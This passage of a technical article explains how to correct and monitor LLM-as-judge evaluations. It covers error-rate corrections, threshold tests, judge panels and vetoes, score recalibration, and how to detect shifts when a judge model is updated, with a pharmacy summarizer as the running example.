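Using the same correction for both models made the result worse than no correction, yet the interval was still narrow enough to look conclusive. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. A small difference in J does not prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

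Developers often can't check the assumption on every kind of text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied a judge's error rates to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. None of the labeled pairs came from two human reviewers, and the study describes applying the rates to such pairs as "plausible but untested". Where error rates vary with a known feature, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for each group of texts.

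### Testing whether a system is good enough

Sometimes a developer needs a decision rather than an estimate. Suppose the pharmacy will release a summarizer only if fewer than 10% of its summaries are unacceptable. For a system exactly at that limit, the judge would fail 16% of all summaries, made up of 7% that are unacceptable and 9% that are acceptable. The pharmacy could release a system only if the judge fails fewer than 16% of its summaries, but a system over the 10% limit could still pass by chance.

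Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, lower this threshold to keep the chance of approving an unacceptable system at about 5%, given the uncertainty in both the judge's results and its error rates. With 10,000 judged summaries and 100 human labels of each kind, the threshold falls from 16% to about 11.5%. This lower threshold is hard to meet because the judge would fail 10% of the summaries even if they were all acceptable. A summarizer would need a true failure rate of about 2.4% to have an even chance of approval.

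If people labeled 200 randomly drawn summaries and no judge were used, an observed failure rate of about 6.5% would be enough. The judge comes closer to matching this if the pharmacy labels 400 acceptable summaries instead of 100, since the main uncertainty is how often the judge fails good ones. The threshold then rises to about 13.6%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6%.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, performance again depended on the judge. Their test beat a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. None of them matched a version given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test, because this raises the chance of approving a bad system.

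### Majority votes, vetoes and regression

Another approach is to combine several judges. In the study of feedback on student programs, Jain and colleagues tested how closely different methods could estimate the share of valid feedback from the six models whose output humans had labeled.

| Method | Error in the estimated share |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
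| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 points |
| Regression with no human-labeled models | 15.8 points |
| Regression with five human-labeled models | 1.2 points |

The majority vote was sensitive to missing verdicts. Judges had failed to return a usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because they misquoted the feedback, and the repair reduced this to 3.5%. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto, which marks feedback invalid if at least four judges reject it.

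The veto missed most of the invalid feedback despite its small error. Its specificity was only 30.9%, up from 19.2% for the majority vote, and its sensitivity was 95.5%. The estimate was close because wrong passes and wrong fails nearly canceled when about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If half were invalid, the same veto would give an estimate of about 82% valid. Jain and colleagues chose the number four using human labels, so another set of judges might need a different number.

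The regression jointly estimates the share of valid feedback for every model and the sensitivity and specificity of every judge. It fits these values to the 196 observed pass rates (14 models graded by 14 judges) while keeping them close to the known human results. Without human labels, it can't separate a judge's generosity from a model's quality. With one labeled model, it did about as well as the veto. Like the correction formula, it assumes that each judge's error rates stay the same across models.

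The 1.2-point figure is also less comparable with 2.8 than it seems, because it is an average over six tests, each with one model held out, while 2.8 is the largest error across the six models. Most of the models were similarly accurate, so predicting the average of the other five for each held-out model would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression did better than that, but a more varied set of models would be a harder test.

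### Why more judges may not help

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If each pair of judges has errors with an average correlation of $r$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

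Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3 1.7B was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found that pooled juries never clearly beat the best single judge.

Majority voting can worsen results even when judges vote independently, if most of them miss a fault. When each judge has a 25% chance of catching a bad text, a majority will usually pass it. A veto by any one judge helps, but no voting rule can catch the 26% of invalid feedback that all 14 judges in the student-program study passed.

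### Recalibrating numerical scores

With a numerical scale, the simplest correction is to subtract the judge's offset from every score. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli estimated the offsets from a sample of human-scored Portuguese essays and tested the correction on 400 others. Most of the improvement came with a sample of just 10 essays. Averaged across the judges, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

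More complex corrections did not help much. Linear equating, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, reduced the error to 154 points, but the difference from the simple offset could be due to chance. Equipercentile equating matches each judge score to the human score at the same percentile. It did worse, with an error of 178 points, because 100 essays were too few to estimate the whole curve reliably.

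The remaining error matters when a score decides who passes. Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 600 and used Nova Lite, a cheap judge that scored about 148 points too low on average.

| Nova Lite's scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 56% of all essays | 1% | 57% |
| Offset removed | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile equating | 14% | 14% | 28% |

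Raising every score by the same amount allowed many good essays that had failed to pass, but it also passed some weak ones. It could not change Nova Lite's ranking of the essays. Some of the remaining 26% may reflect errors in the human scores, since each essay had only one human score. Even so, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions from these scores without human help.

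### What each format allows

| Judge's output | What a correction can estimate | What it can't fix | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail verdict | The true pass rate | Which verdicts are wrong | 2 |
| Separate pass/fail criteria | The true pass rate on each criterion and the average weighted score | Which verdicts are wrong | 2 per criterion |
| A 1–5 scale | The average score, or the share of texts at each level | Mistakes in the ranking | 1 for an offset, 20 for all the levels |

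A corrected pass rate describes a group of texts, not individual ones. In the example with a true rate of 80%, a summary that the judge passes has a 92% chance of being acceptable, and one that it fails has a 36% chance. The formula doesn't show which of the failed summaries are acceptable, but the pharmacy could have a person check them.

If the judge marks each criterion separately, the pharmacy can correct each pass rate and then apply its weights to get the true average score. It can't work out from the corrected pass rates how many summaries pass every criterion, because that depends on whether the failures fall on the same summaries. For that, it would have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the combined verdict.

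For a scale with several levels, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each score to texts at each true level. A 1–5 scale requires 20 values, four independent probabilities for each of the five true levels. In a simulation with six levels and 200 labels, a judge that favored the middle put 312 of 1,000 papers in "weak accept", when only 250 belonged there. The correction reduced this to 265, but the corrected counts varied much more from run to run. If people rarely use a level, merging it with its neighbor makes the estimates more stable.

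### When the judge changes

A correction can stop working when a provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
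| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even between successive versions of Claude Sonnet. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average would fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Estimating a new offset for each version from 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and 95% of such corrections were within 13 points.

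Developers can detect a shift without new human scores by having both versions of the judge score the same essays. Comparing the two scores for each essay keeps differences in quality between essays from hiding the shift. With 20 essays, a paired t-test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human scores was less efficient, detecting the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays.

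For other scales, a rough guide to the number of texts needed for an 80% chance of detection is

$$m \approx 8\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the score changes}}{\text{smallest shift that matters}}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a shift in leniency takes more texts with a pass/fail judge than with a numerical one, because many verdicts stay the same even when the judge becomes more lenient. If all the changes go in one direction, at least six verdicts must change for the shift to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a new version of the judge passes an extra 10% of texts, a set of 60 would contain six such changes on average. Including borderline texts makes a shift easier to detect.

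A judge model can also become unavailable. During the audit, the provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. He noticed when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed in a routine check that had every judge score a fixed set of 12 essays.

### A monitoring routine

The pharmacy could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before using the judge, have pharmacists label about 200 summaries, including plenty of unacceptable ones. Record the judge's sensitivity and specificity along with the exact model version, prompt and settings.
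2. Set aside 60 to 100 of these summaries as a fixed test set, and run the judge on them every week and after any change to the model or prompt. Weekly tests with a 5% false alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year, so repeat the test before acting on one.
3. If the judge has changed, run it again on all the labeled summaries and recalculate its error rates. The existing human labels are still valid for this.
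4. If the summarizer has changed, have pharmacists label a new random sample of its output. The fixed test set can't show whether the judge misses a new kind of mistake.
5. Each month, have a pharmacist read some randomly chosen summaries that the judge passed. This is the only check in the routine that can reveal problems the judge never reports in everyday use.
6. Keep the old summaries. To compare results from before and after a judge update, grade both sets with the new version and apply its own correction.
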